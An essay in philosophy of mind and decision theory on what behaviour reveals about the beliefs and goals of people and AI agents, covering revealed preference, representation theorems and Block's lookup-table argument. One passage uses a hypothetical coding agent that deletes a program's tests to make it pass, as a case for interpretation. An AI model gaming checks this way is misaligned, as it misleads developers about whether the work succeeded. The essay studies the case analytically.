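Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think observers should start by attributing a mind to anything that seems to have one, and withdraw the attribution if they find a reason to. They argue that if years of letters would convince us that an unseen pen-pal had a mind, learning that the pen-pal was a machine should not by itself change our view. This reverses the economy rule, but by Bennett's reasoning neither starting point should matter much once someone can test the competing explanations.

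People's readiness to see minds is weak evidence that minds are present. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute intentions even to simple shapes moving in an animated film. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such impressions can be wrong, and examine two ways critics try to explain them away.

Some critics point to failures on slightly altered tasks. In an old riddle, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a common human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

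The comparison shows that an isolated lapse is compatible with an ability to reason. The best explanation of the lapse is probably that a familiar question prompted a familiar answer. This explanation does not appeal to the agent's reasons, but an observer who accepts it can still explain most of the agent's other conduct by its beliefs.

Widespread failures would be different. Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that such people are possible, because we would not credit anyone with a concept if they missed the simplest inferences that depend on it. Language models sometimes look like Stich's people, since a model that can solve difficult problems may still miscount the letters in a word. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that models receive text in chunks often longer than a letter, so miscounting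 may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

Other critics say that a model is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this description undermines explanations that appeal to beliefs only if it competes with them and explains more than they do. Facts about neurons do not usually stop us from explaining what people do by their beliefs. "It predicts the next word" also fits whatever a model writes, so we cannot use it to predict what the model will write. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can keep track of what people believe implies that it will do well on new stories about people with false beliefs.

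They make an exception for claims to be conscious. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, and this may fully explain why models produce similar descriptions. But people also often write about what they want, so the same reasoning should make us doubt a model that says it wants to help. To credit it with that desire, an observer would need to see it help in many different situations, including some where it had to find an unfamiliar way to help.

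Grzankowski and colleagues think there can be good grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but they are much more cautious about consciousness. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a more pragmatic view. They say we attribute mental states to other people because this lets us predict their behaviour without knowing the mechanics behind it, and they consider when it would make sense to treat models the same way.

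Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. It may have wanted only to get rid of the error messages, or it may have wanted a working program and believed that the tests were faulty. An interpretationist would give it a new project with tests that were plainly correct and see whether it deleted those as well. A representationalist would also look for an internal state that represented the tests as faulty, and check whether changing that state changed what the agent did. Hofweber and colleagues would need to know whether its training had rewarded truth before they could call any such state a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues could start with either explanation. If the agent's behaviour changed with irrelevant details of the request, they would check whether something else, such as the way the model receives text, accounted for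 the change before abandoning the explanation. If the agent deleted tests in some projects and repaired programs in others, though the projects did not differ in any way relevant to either goal, Browning and Theunissen's approach would allow an observer to stop looking for its reasons and look for a different kind of cause.

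## Evidence from choices: what can be proved about preferences, beliefs and goals

Interpreting an alarm call or a coding agent's behaviour takes judgement at nearly every step. Economists study a narrower kind of conduct, what people buy at known prices, and can prove exactly which patterns of buying are compatible with consistent preferences. Computer scientists have since proved related theorems on what can be inferred about an artificial agent's goals and beliefs from its choices.

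### Revealed preference

Suppose a shopper spends her fruit money on apples and pears. One week apples cost 2 a kilo and pears cost 1, and the next week the prices are reversed.

| | Cost of 4 kg apples and 1 kg pears | Cost of 1 kg apples and 4 kg pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples 2, pears 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 kg apples, 1 kg pears |
| Week 2: apples 1, pears 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 kg apples, 4 kg pears |

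If she always prefers more fruit to less, and her tastes have not changed, these choices conflict. In week 1 she could have bought the basket of mostly pears for 6 and spent the remaining 3 on another kilo of each fruit. She bought mostly apples instead, so she must prefer that basket to the one with mostly pears. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 shows that she prefers the basket with mostly pears.

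If she instead buys mostly the cheaper fruit each week, she spends 6, and the basket she did not buy would have cost 9. An economist who assumes that she spent all she had will conclude that she could not afford the other basket. Neither purchase then shows which basket she prefers, so the two purchases do not conflict. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, notes that this assumption about spending is sometimes questionable.

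Economists call one basket "revealed preferred" to another if a shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and "strictly revealed preferred" if the other cost less. Her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if they contain no chain of baskets in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

The axiom refers to chains because comparing baskets two at a time would miss some conflicts. Suppose another shopper buys one kilo of fruit a week and always takes the kind with the middle price. When apples cost 2, pears 1 and plums 3, she buys apples. When pears cost 2, plums 1 and apples 3, she buys pears. When plums cost 2, apples 1 and pears 3, she buys plums. She has revealed a preference for apples over pears, for pears over plums and for plums over apples, though no two of the purchases conflict on their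 own.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything that consistent preferences imply about purchases like these. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function on which more is always better and every basket she bought is at least as good as anything else she could have afforded. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain that without some assumption like "more is better", every set of purchases would pass, because it would fit a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

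The proof shows how to build a utility function. For the swapped purchases, with *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of pears, this method can give the smaller of 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. But √*a* + √*b* fits the same purchases, and the two functions lead to different choices at other prices. If apples cost 3 and pears 1, a shopper with 12 to spend who maximised √*a* + √*b* would buy 1 kilo of apples and 9 of pears. A shopper who maximised the first function would buy only pears. So even a shopper who passes the test has not revealed exactly what she values.

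### What passing the test proves

A shopper can also satisfy GARP without weighing anything up. If she always spends half her money on each fruit, purely from habit, her purchases happen to maximise *a* × *b* at any prices, so she is rational in the economists' sense.

In 1962 Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their money. With 12 to spend, they buy on average 3 kilos of apples when apples cost 2 a kilo, and 6 kilos when they cost 1. They buy more apples when the price falls, as a sensible shopper would, but only because the same money can buy more.

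*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts that Stephen Bronars built on Becker's idea in 1987 by examining how often a revealed preference test would catch people who choose at random. The two-week test above would rarely catch them. Suppose the shopper has 9 to spend each week. In week 1, a third of the baskets that use up her money, those with more than 3 kilos of apples, would have cost less in week 2, and a third of her possible baskets in week 2 would have cost less in week 1. Her choices conflict only if she picks from both of these thirds, so a random chooser fails one time in nine. Passing this test is therefore almost no evidence that she has preferences.

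The test is harder to pass by luck when there are more budgets and they overlap more. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested OpenAI's language model GPT and human subjects on budgets for which 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers failed. Both scored highly. This is good evidence that GPT was not choosing at random, but it does not show whether GPT weighed its options or followed a simple rule, such as spending half the budget on each good.

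In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), by contrast, each type of problem had only ten budgets, and between 23 and 68 per cent of randomly generated sets of choices passed, depending on how the researchers generated them. In records of real shopping, consumers face different prices and incomes, so the test's power to detect violations varies from one consumer to another, as *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes. If a shopper's income keeps rising while prices stay the same, she cannot fail the test, because she could never have afforded a later basket in an earlier week. One remedy is to subtract random choosers' pass rate from that of the people under study. For the two-week test, even a perfect record would then score only one ninth.

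Some failures are also larger than others. Afriat proposed measuring a failure by how much the budgets would have to shrink before the conflict disappeared. For the shopper who bought mostly the more expensive fruit each week, they would have to shrink by a third, because each week the basket she passed over cost two thirds of what she spent. The reduction would be much smaller for a careful shopper who occasionally slips.

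### Sen's polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that some choices that look inconsistent are sensible. He imagined a dinner guest who takes nothing when offered a bowl containing one apple, but would take an apple if the bowl contained two. If we record her options only as "apple" and "nothing", she seems to prefer nothing to an apple, but adding a second apple, which she leaves in the bowl, reverses that preference. The usual conditions for consistent choice forbid this. Her choices make sense once we know that she likes apples and thinks it rude to take the last one.

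Other reasons have the same effect. Someone who would accept an invitation to tea might go home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about the host from the offer. The shopper who always buys the middle-priced fruit may likewise suspect that the cheapest fruit is bad. Under GARP, a price is only something she has to pay, so her caution counts as a contradiction.

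An observer can remove the guest's inconsistency by describing her options in more detail. Taking one of two apples is different from taking the last one, and she prefers only the first to going without. But an observer who could draw any distinction could describe every shopper as consistent. The woman who bought mostly the more expensive fruit might prefer apples in week 1 and pears in week 2. We reject that description because the date of a purchase is not usually a reason to prefer one fruit to another, whereas politeness is a reason to leave the last apple.

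Sen concluded that we cannot call choices consistent or inconsistent without referring to the aims, values or norms behind them. This seems right, and it limits what economists can achieve without discussing motives. They can prove that a set of choices violates an axiom without knowing why the person made them. But to decide whether the violation was irrational, they need to know what she thought she was choosing between and why it mattered to her.

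### Representation theorems

The results of most choices are uncertain. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), gave axioms for preferences among acts whose results depend on things the agent does not know. She must be able to rank any two acts, and if she prefers one act to a second and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. Her ranking of two acts must also depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, we can represent her as assigning probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to the possible outcomes, and as preferring acts with higher expected utility. Theorems of this kind are called representation theorems.

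The woman with the umbrella might assign rain a probability of 0.7. Suppose taking the umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 5 if it does not, while leaving it has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking it is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, and that of leaving it is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she takes it.

Savage's theorem shows that someone with suitable preferences can be described in this way. It does not show that she has these probabilities and utilities in any other sense, or that they explain what she does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that picks every action at random. It may be possible to assign even this agent a utility function and a model of the world, though it clearly needs neither to act as it does.

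The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a sharper objection in 2000. He multiplied each probability in Savage's representation by 9 and added 1, so that impossible things get a degree of belief of 1 and certain things get 10. The woman's degree of belief is then 7.3 in rain and 3.7 in no rain. Even allowing for the different scale, these numbers break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11, while her certainty that it will either rain or not is 10.

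She can still make the same choices if she uses a different rule. For each act, she multiplies the utility in each case by the new degree of belief, adds the results and subtracts the sum of the utilities.

| | Expected utility, with probabilities | Zynda's alternative, with rescaled beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 | 7.3 × 8 + 3.7 × 5 − 13 = 63.9 |
| Leave it | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 7.3 × 0 + 3.7 × 10 − 10 = 27 |

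Each figure in the last column is nine times the expected utility, so the two rules always rank acts in the same order. No choice she could make would show whether her beliefs obey the laws of probability and she maximises expected utility, or her beliefs break those laws and she maximises something else.

One reply is that Zynda has only changed the units, as when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That may well be the best way to understand the two descriptions, but then whether degrees of belief add up to certainty depends partly on how we choose to measure them. Temperatures likewise add up differently in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and nobody thinks this reflects a fact about heat. Someone who thinks that rational beliefs really must obey the laws of probability therefore needs an argument that does not rest on choices alone. Hofweber and colleagues take one such argument, an appeal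 to accuracy, from Joyce.

Savage's account of beliefs also relies on an assumption that choices cannot confirm. He derived a unique set of probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world. Without that assumption, someone who thinks rain is unlikely but cares more about every outcome on wet days could make all the same choices as someone who thinks rain is likely.

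### Goals and failures to pursue them

Savage's axioms rule out many ordinary failings. To infer what a fallible agent wants, an observer must also know how it errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot determine both.

They assume the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every possible situation, which they call its policy. They then split the agent into a goal and a planner. The goal, or reward function, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner turns goals into policies and contains all the agent's good sense and biases. A planner *p* and a goal *R* are compatible with a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer has to find the right pair.

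Every goal is compatible with every policy, because some planner would produce that policy whatever goal it was given. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three pairs of planner and goal that fit any agent. Suppose the woman's whole policy is to take her umbrella when it is cloudy and leave it behind when the sky is clear.

| Planner | Goal | Why she takes the umbrella under clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate score | *R*: 1 for doing what her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Taking it scores 1 and leaving it scores 0 |
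| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −*R*: the same scores with the sign reversed | Taking it scores −1 and leaving it scores 0 |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever its goal | None: everything scores 0 | The planner prescribes it regardless of the scores |

More sensible explanations also have opposites that fit the same behaviour. If she wants to stay dry and plans fairly well, her behaviour also fits someone who wants to get wet but plans in ways that tend to defeat her own aims.

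More observation would not help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer might naturally prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long.

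1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the goal. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the pairs in the table with a few short instructions. So none of these pairs is much longer than a million bits.
3. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible. Reversing the signs also takes only a short instruction, so every sensible explanation is about as simple as its mirror image.

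The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could build the answer into a language by making the sensible explanation a single symbol. But in any language that expresses these instructions briefly, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish the rational planner from the anti-rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three in the table, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They do not prove this, but their reasons are that a full account of someone's biases needs a great deal of numerical detail, and that people's judgements about what is irrational vary with culture and even with the order of questions. In one experiment they mention, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than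 for wine. A description of a shopper's biases would have to include such differences. But their main result needs only the tie, which they prove convincingly.

Someone like Dennett or Davidson could reply that the anti-rational planner is not a real alternative. If a woman reliably acts to stay dry, it makes little sense to say that she wants to get wet and always fails. This is a reasonable answer to the most perverse pairs, but it is less useful in everyday cases. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke and be acting sensibly, or she may want to give up and be unable to. Her purchases fit both accounts, and a rule of interpreting people as rationally as possible would favour the first, which many smokers reject.

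People do judge one another's goals and failings, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these from observation. The theorem supports only part of this, because it shows that people need assumptions that policies cannot supply but does not cover other kinds of evidence. The three planners would respond differently if someone changed the agent's goal from the inside, so a scientist who could find and alter the states that represent the woman's goals might be able to tell the planners apart.

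### What a competent agent's choices reveal about its world

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and tries to work out the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues' observer instead gives the agent goals and uses its choices to work out how the environment behaves.

Suppose a robot is in a building with an unreliable door, which opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed. An observer who has never seen the door asks the robot to press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens no more than 50 times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than 50 times. It cannot control how often the door opens, so a competent robot presses the button for the likelier result, which is blue. The observer repeats the request with a higher number each time, and the robot switches to red at around 70. She concludes that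 the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that this method works for any agent that is competent across enough goals of this kind. They measure the difficulty of a goal by its depth *n*, the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. An agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If the true probability that an action leads to a certain result is *P*, the observer's estimate will be wrong by at most

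√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For the door, with *P* = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. The estimates improve as the agent can handle deeper goals, even if it often fails at them.

The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can perfectly achieve goals that concern only its next step even if its policy places no useful limit on these probabilities, so success at such goals does not show that the agent has learned how its world works.

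The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions and required competence at far fewer goals. For agents that act at random, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because a robot could meet a standard of one half by guessing. On an either-or goal like the one about the door, a robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choice would reveal nothing about the door.

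Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at deep goals.

The title of the paper claims that general agents "contain" world models. The proof supports this only in the sense that an observer can calculate a model from what the agent would do, however the agent was built, so the agent's dispositions carry all the information in the model. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent itself knows. Unlike Savage's representation, which may have nothing to do with how the world is, their method recovers the true probabilities,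 because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An agent can have an exact model of what follows each action without knowing whether one result causes another. For example, it may know that patients who take a drug usually end up with low blood pressure and good health, but not whether the low pressure causes the good health. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in its own environment without this knowledge. But the agent may need it if the environment changes.

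In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent's choices after such a change. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the observer can see how much utility each decision produces, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

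The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows that A succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent, so it prefers A. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original population, 40 per cent of patients had that level without the drug. Among those patients, A succeeds for everyone and B for half.

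The observer can infer that, under the new conditions, the AI must expect A to succeed for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure would have been at that level in any case. The AI has never seen the other 60 per cent at that level, so it might expect A to succeed for all of them, some or none, and its overall estimate for A could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, its estimate for B could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Since these ranges overlap, it might prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit all the AI's past behaviour. In one, A would succeed for 80 per cent of the new patients and B for 20 per cent. In the other, A would succeed for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent.

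If 80 per cent of the original patients had been at that level, with the same success rates among them, the estimate for A would have been at least 80 per cent and the estimate for B at most 60. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. An observer can generally predict more about an agent's behaviour in a new setting when the agent has often met similar conditions before, and Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they have seen.

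They also consider whether an observer could tell if the AI believes its own decisions are fair. They define a decision as fair to a patient if, according to the AI's model, it would have served her equally well had she belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI's believing that its decisions are fair. The observer therefore cannot establish from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or even that it believes they are nearly fair.

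The two theorems do not conflict, because they start from different assumptions and answer different questions.

| | Richens and colleagues | Bellot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What do the agent's choices reveal about its environment? | What do its past choices reveal about its choices in a changed environment? |
| Assumed about the agent | It succeeds nearly as often as possible at many goals with several steps | It maximises expected utility by its own causal model, and is right about the effects of its decisions where the observer has watched it |
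| What the observer has | The agent's choice for any goal she gives it | Data on its decisions, their results and the utility they produced |
| Result | An estimate of the environment's probabilities, with a known maximum error | A range of beliefs the agent might have, which sometimes rules out a decision |

Neither theorem proves that an agent is rational. Bellot and colleagues assume that it is, in the sense of maximising expected utility, though they show how to relax this assumption. Their bounds widen if the agent is only roughly right about its environment, or if it pursues something correlated with the utility the observer measures rather than that utility itself. An observer who doesn't know how the agent's goal relates to the measured utility can't predict anything. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds, which an observer could check, so their result is the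 better guide to what behaviour alone can establish.

### Simulated agents with known motives

These theorems describe ideal observers. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how well trained classifiers could do in practice. They needed agents whose motives they already knew, so they had a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters travelling through a simulated grid world. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems, which were outlooks on how to behave rather than beliefs about facts. The belief systems came from the game Dungeons & Dragons, and each combined an attitude to morality (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic).

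Starace and Soule trained neural networks to identify characters' motives and belief systems from more than a million records of what the characters did. The networks identified motives with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, but the best network identified the belief system only 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for the full profile of motive and belief system was also 34.0 per cent, which is 12.2 times the 2.8 per cent that guessing would give.

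The figure of 12.2 makes the networks sound better at identifying belief systems than they were. A network that identified every motive and guessed the belief system at random would already score four times chance on the full profile. Identifying belief systems multiplied that score by about three.

Motives were easy to identify partly because Starace and Soule defined them by patterns of behaviour. A character motivated by speed used as few actions as possible, so the number of actions was a strong clue to that motive. The belief systems had no such distinctive pattern. A character might help another traveller from kindness, in the hope of a favour or to gain an ally. The networks identified chaotic evil characters most often, at 59.4 per cent of the time, and lawful neutral ones least often, at 23.2 per cent.

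Some of the errors may have arisen because Llama did not play the characters as instructed. In one episode, a warden offered a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character instead reported the abuse to higher authorities, explaining that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. Starace and Soule suggest that Llama's safety training often kept its evil characters from acting cruelly. If so, an observer who judged such a character to be good would be marked wrong because Llama had been told to play an evil one, even though the judgement fitted everything the character did. The networks also did worse on characters played by other language models, so the figure of 34.0 per cent applies to Llama's performances and is not a general limit on what behaviour reveals.

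## A thought experiment: identical behaviour produced by a lookup table

An observer who cannot tell from an agent's choices what it wants may still be confident that it wants something. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this confidence could be misplaced. He described a machine that replies to anything anyone types as sensibly as a person would, but only looks up replies that people wrote in advance. If he is right that such a machine has no thoughts, thinking must involve more than behaving sensibly.

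### Turing's test

The idea that Block attacked grew out of a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance over many trials. Turing offered the test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. He thought passing was enough for a machine to count as thinking, but not necessary, since a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's.

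Language models can now pass a short Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a controlled study in which judges talked for five minutes to a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Developers have released much stronger models since.

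Judges also picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA to imitate a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Block mentions that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to decide whether a machine thinks by how easily people are fooled.

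### Repairing the definition

Block wanted to refute the best version of the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so he improved the test before attacking it. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He considered four definitions.

- *Intelligence is passing the test.* This makes the test infallible. But a machine could pass by luck, and a thinker could fail because she was tired.
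- *Intelligence is being disposed to pass the test.* A lucky pass no longer counts, but the definition still depends on judges, who may fall for a mindless program or reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical.
- *Intelligence is being disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.* This removes the judge. But a thinker who is paralysed, or who believes it is safer to seem stupid, is not disposed to reply sensibly.
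- *Intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.* The paralysed thinker and the one who plays stupid both have this capacity, though neither uses it.

It would be hard to say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, but Block assumed for the sake of argument that a behaviourist could do it.

He then tested the last definition against the objections that had led most philosophers to reject behaviourism about states such as desire and pain. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had argued that what a desire leads someone to do depends on her beliefs and other desires, as with the woman and her umbrella. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it. Perfect actors could also show every sign of pain without feeling any.

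None of this seems to damage the capacity definition. Someone who hides her intelligence still has the capacity to reply sensibly. And it is hard to see how anyone could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent. Block therefore needed a new kind of counterexample.

### The machine

Suppose a team of programmers lists every exchange that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the list is finite. The programmers keep only the exchanges in which everything the second person types is sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine how one particular person would answer. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

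1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
5. They continue in this way until the hour is up.

In a more compact version, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on.

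The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it meets the capacity definition. Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the table.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop treating his play as evidence that he was good at chess. A two-way radio also gives out sensible replies that are not its own, but someone at the other end hears the question and answers it. The people who wrote the replies for Block's machine don't hear the judge, so the capacity to respond to the judge belongs to the machine. That is why the machine is a counterexample to the definition and the radio is not.

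Block holds that an identical machine formed by cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He admits he cannot say exactly how rich a system's processing has to be for it to count as intelligent, though he suggests that general principles of learning and problem solving may be relevant. He thinks the counterexample works anyway, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one.

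The lookup machine is an extreme version of Bennett's animal, whose brain has thousands of separate mechanisms. Anyone who agrees with Block about the machine has some reason to doubt that such an animal would have beliefs.

The same problem arises for skill as for speech. Block imagines creatures whose eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such series could occur in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. A robot with the right table would do whatever an intelligent being would do in the same situation. Like Ryle's recruit, it would turn back if it found a stream on the wrong side of the path.

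### What psychologism claims

Block uses "psychologism" to mean the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He holds that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do, would do and could do, whatever their inputs, and yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

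This can sound like prejudice in favour of minds that work like ours. Block answers with a story about Martians who behave just as we do. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two species think in quite different ways, much as machines built by two engineers might. One engineer's machine might reason directly with English sentences, while the other's first translates them into a logical notation, which takes extra work but makes the rules of reasoning simpler. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of such differences.

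Psychologism does not imply that conclusion. It implies only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, and leaves open how many kinds are good enough for it. Someone can accept that Martians, octopuses and some computers think, each through a different kind of processing, and still deny that a lookup table thinks.

Block concedes that he has not quite proved his thesis as stated, because he has not shown that the machine could match a real person in every respect. For example, the machine runs out of replies after an hour. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic might reply that only tiredness, limited memory and death stop a person from going on, whereas the machine's limit is part of its design. Block agrees that this is probably true. But to say it, the critic has to separate a person's ability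 to use language from her memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not supposed to rely on such claims about inner mechanisms.

### How large the table would be

Suppose the judge can choose among only 10,000 inputs at each turn. The tree needs 10,000 branches for the first turn. Any of the 10,000 inputs could follow each of these, so it needs 100 million for the second. Each further turn multiplies the number by 10,000, so after 20 turns the tree has (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ branches, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

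Real judges could type far more than 10,000 things. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation of 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree would be smaller, because it branches only when the judge types. If the judge types half of the sentences, it has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is far too many to store.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of common words. He estimates that this allows 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different inputs in a single turn. Over 50 exchanges, the tree would have more than 10¹⁸³⁰⁰ branches. (He gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which does not match his own figures.)

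The table is so large because it cannot reuse anything. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. The table needs a separate branch for each possible name, such as Pradeep, Fred or Michio, and has to repeat the rest of the conversation in each, although only the name differs. An ordinary program would store the name in one place and insert it where needed. Programmers who kept removing repetition in this way, and wanted the result to pass the test, would have to solve the problems that artificial intelligence researchers work on.

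Block thought the table's size was irrelevant because behaviourists were saying what intelligence is, and a possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build it. He seems right, but someone who wants to know whether an actual machine or animal thinks also needs to know whether it could be using such a table.

### The amended definition

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, held that the task of intelligence is to keep the number of possibilities a system must search from growing exponentially. At a conference in 1978, Dennett used this idea to defend the behavioural definition against an early version of Block's paper. On the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any input in a way that avoids this exponential growth. The lookup table does not meet this definition because each extra turn multiplies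 its size.

The amendment places a condition on how a system produces its replies, so anyone who adopts it accepts the main point in dispute, that two systems could behave alike and differ in intelligence. Block therefore counts the amendment as a form of psychologism, though he rejects it as a definition.

One of his complaints is that "averts" is ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion completely, human beings may not qualify, since our own methods might break down in the same way on long enough tasks. If it only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of the table might qualify.

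Block's other complaint is that the amendment was devised just to exclude one counterexample, and that others will follow. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out which keys your fingers would press. It solves the same equations over and over, so there is no combinatorial explosion. Block thinks it would be calculating paths and not thinking your thoughts. This example is much less convincing than the lookup table, because the simulation has something corresponding to every process in your brain. Block seems to have had doubts about this part of the paper. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that he said a similar claim, about a robot run by a description of a person's psychology, went too far.

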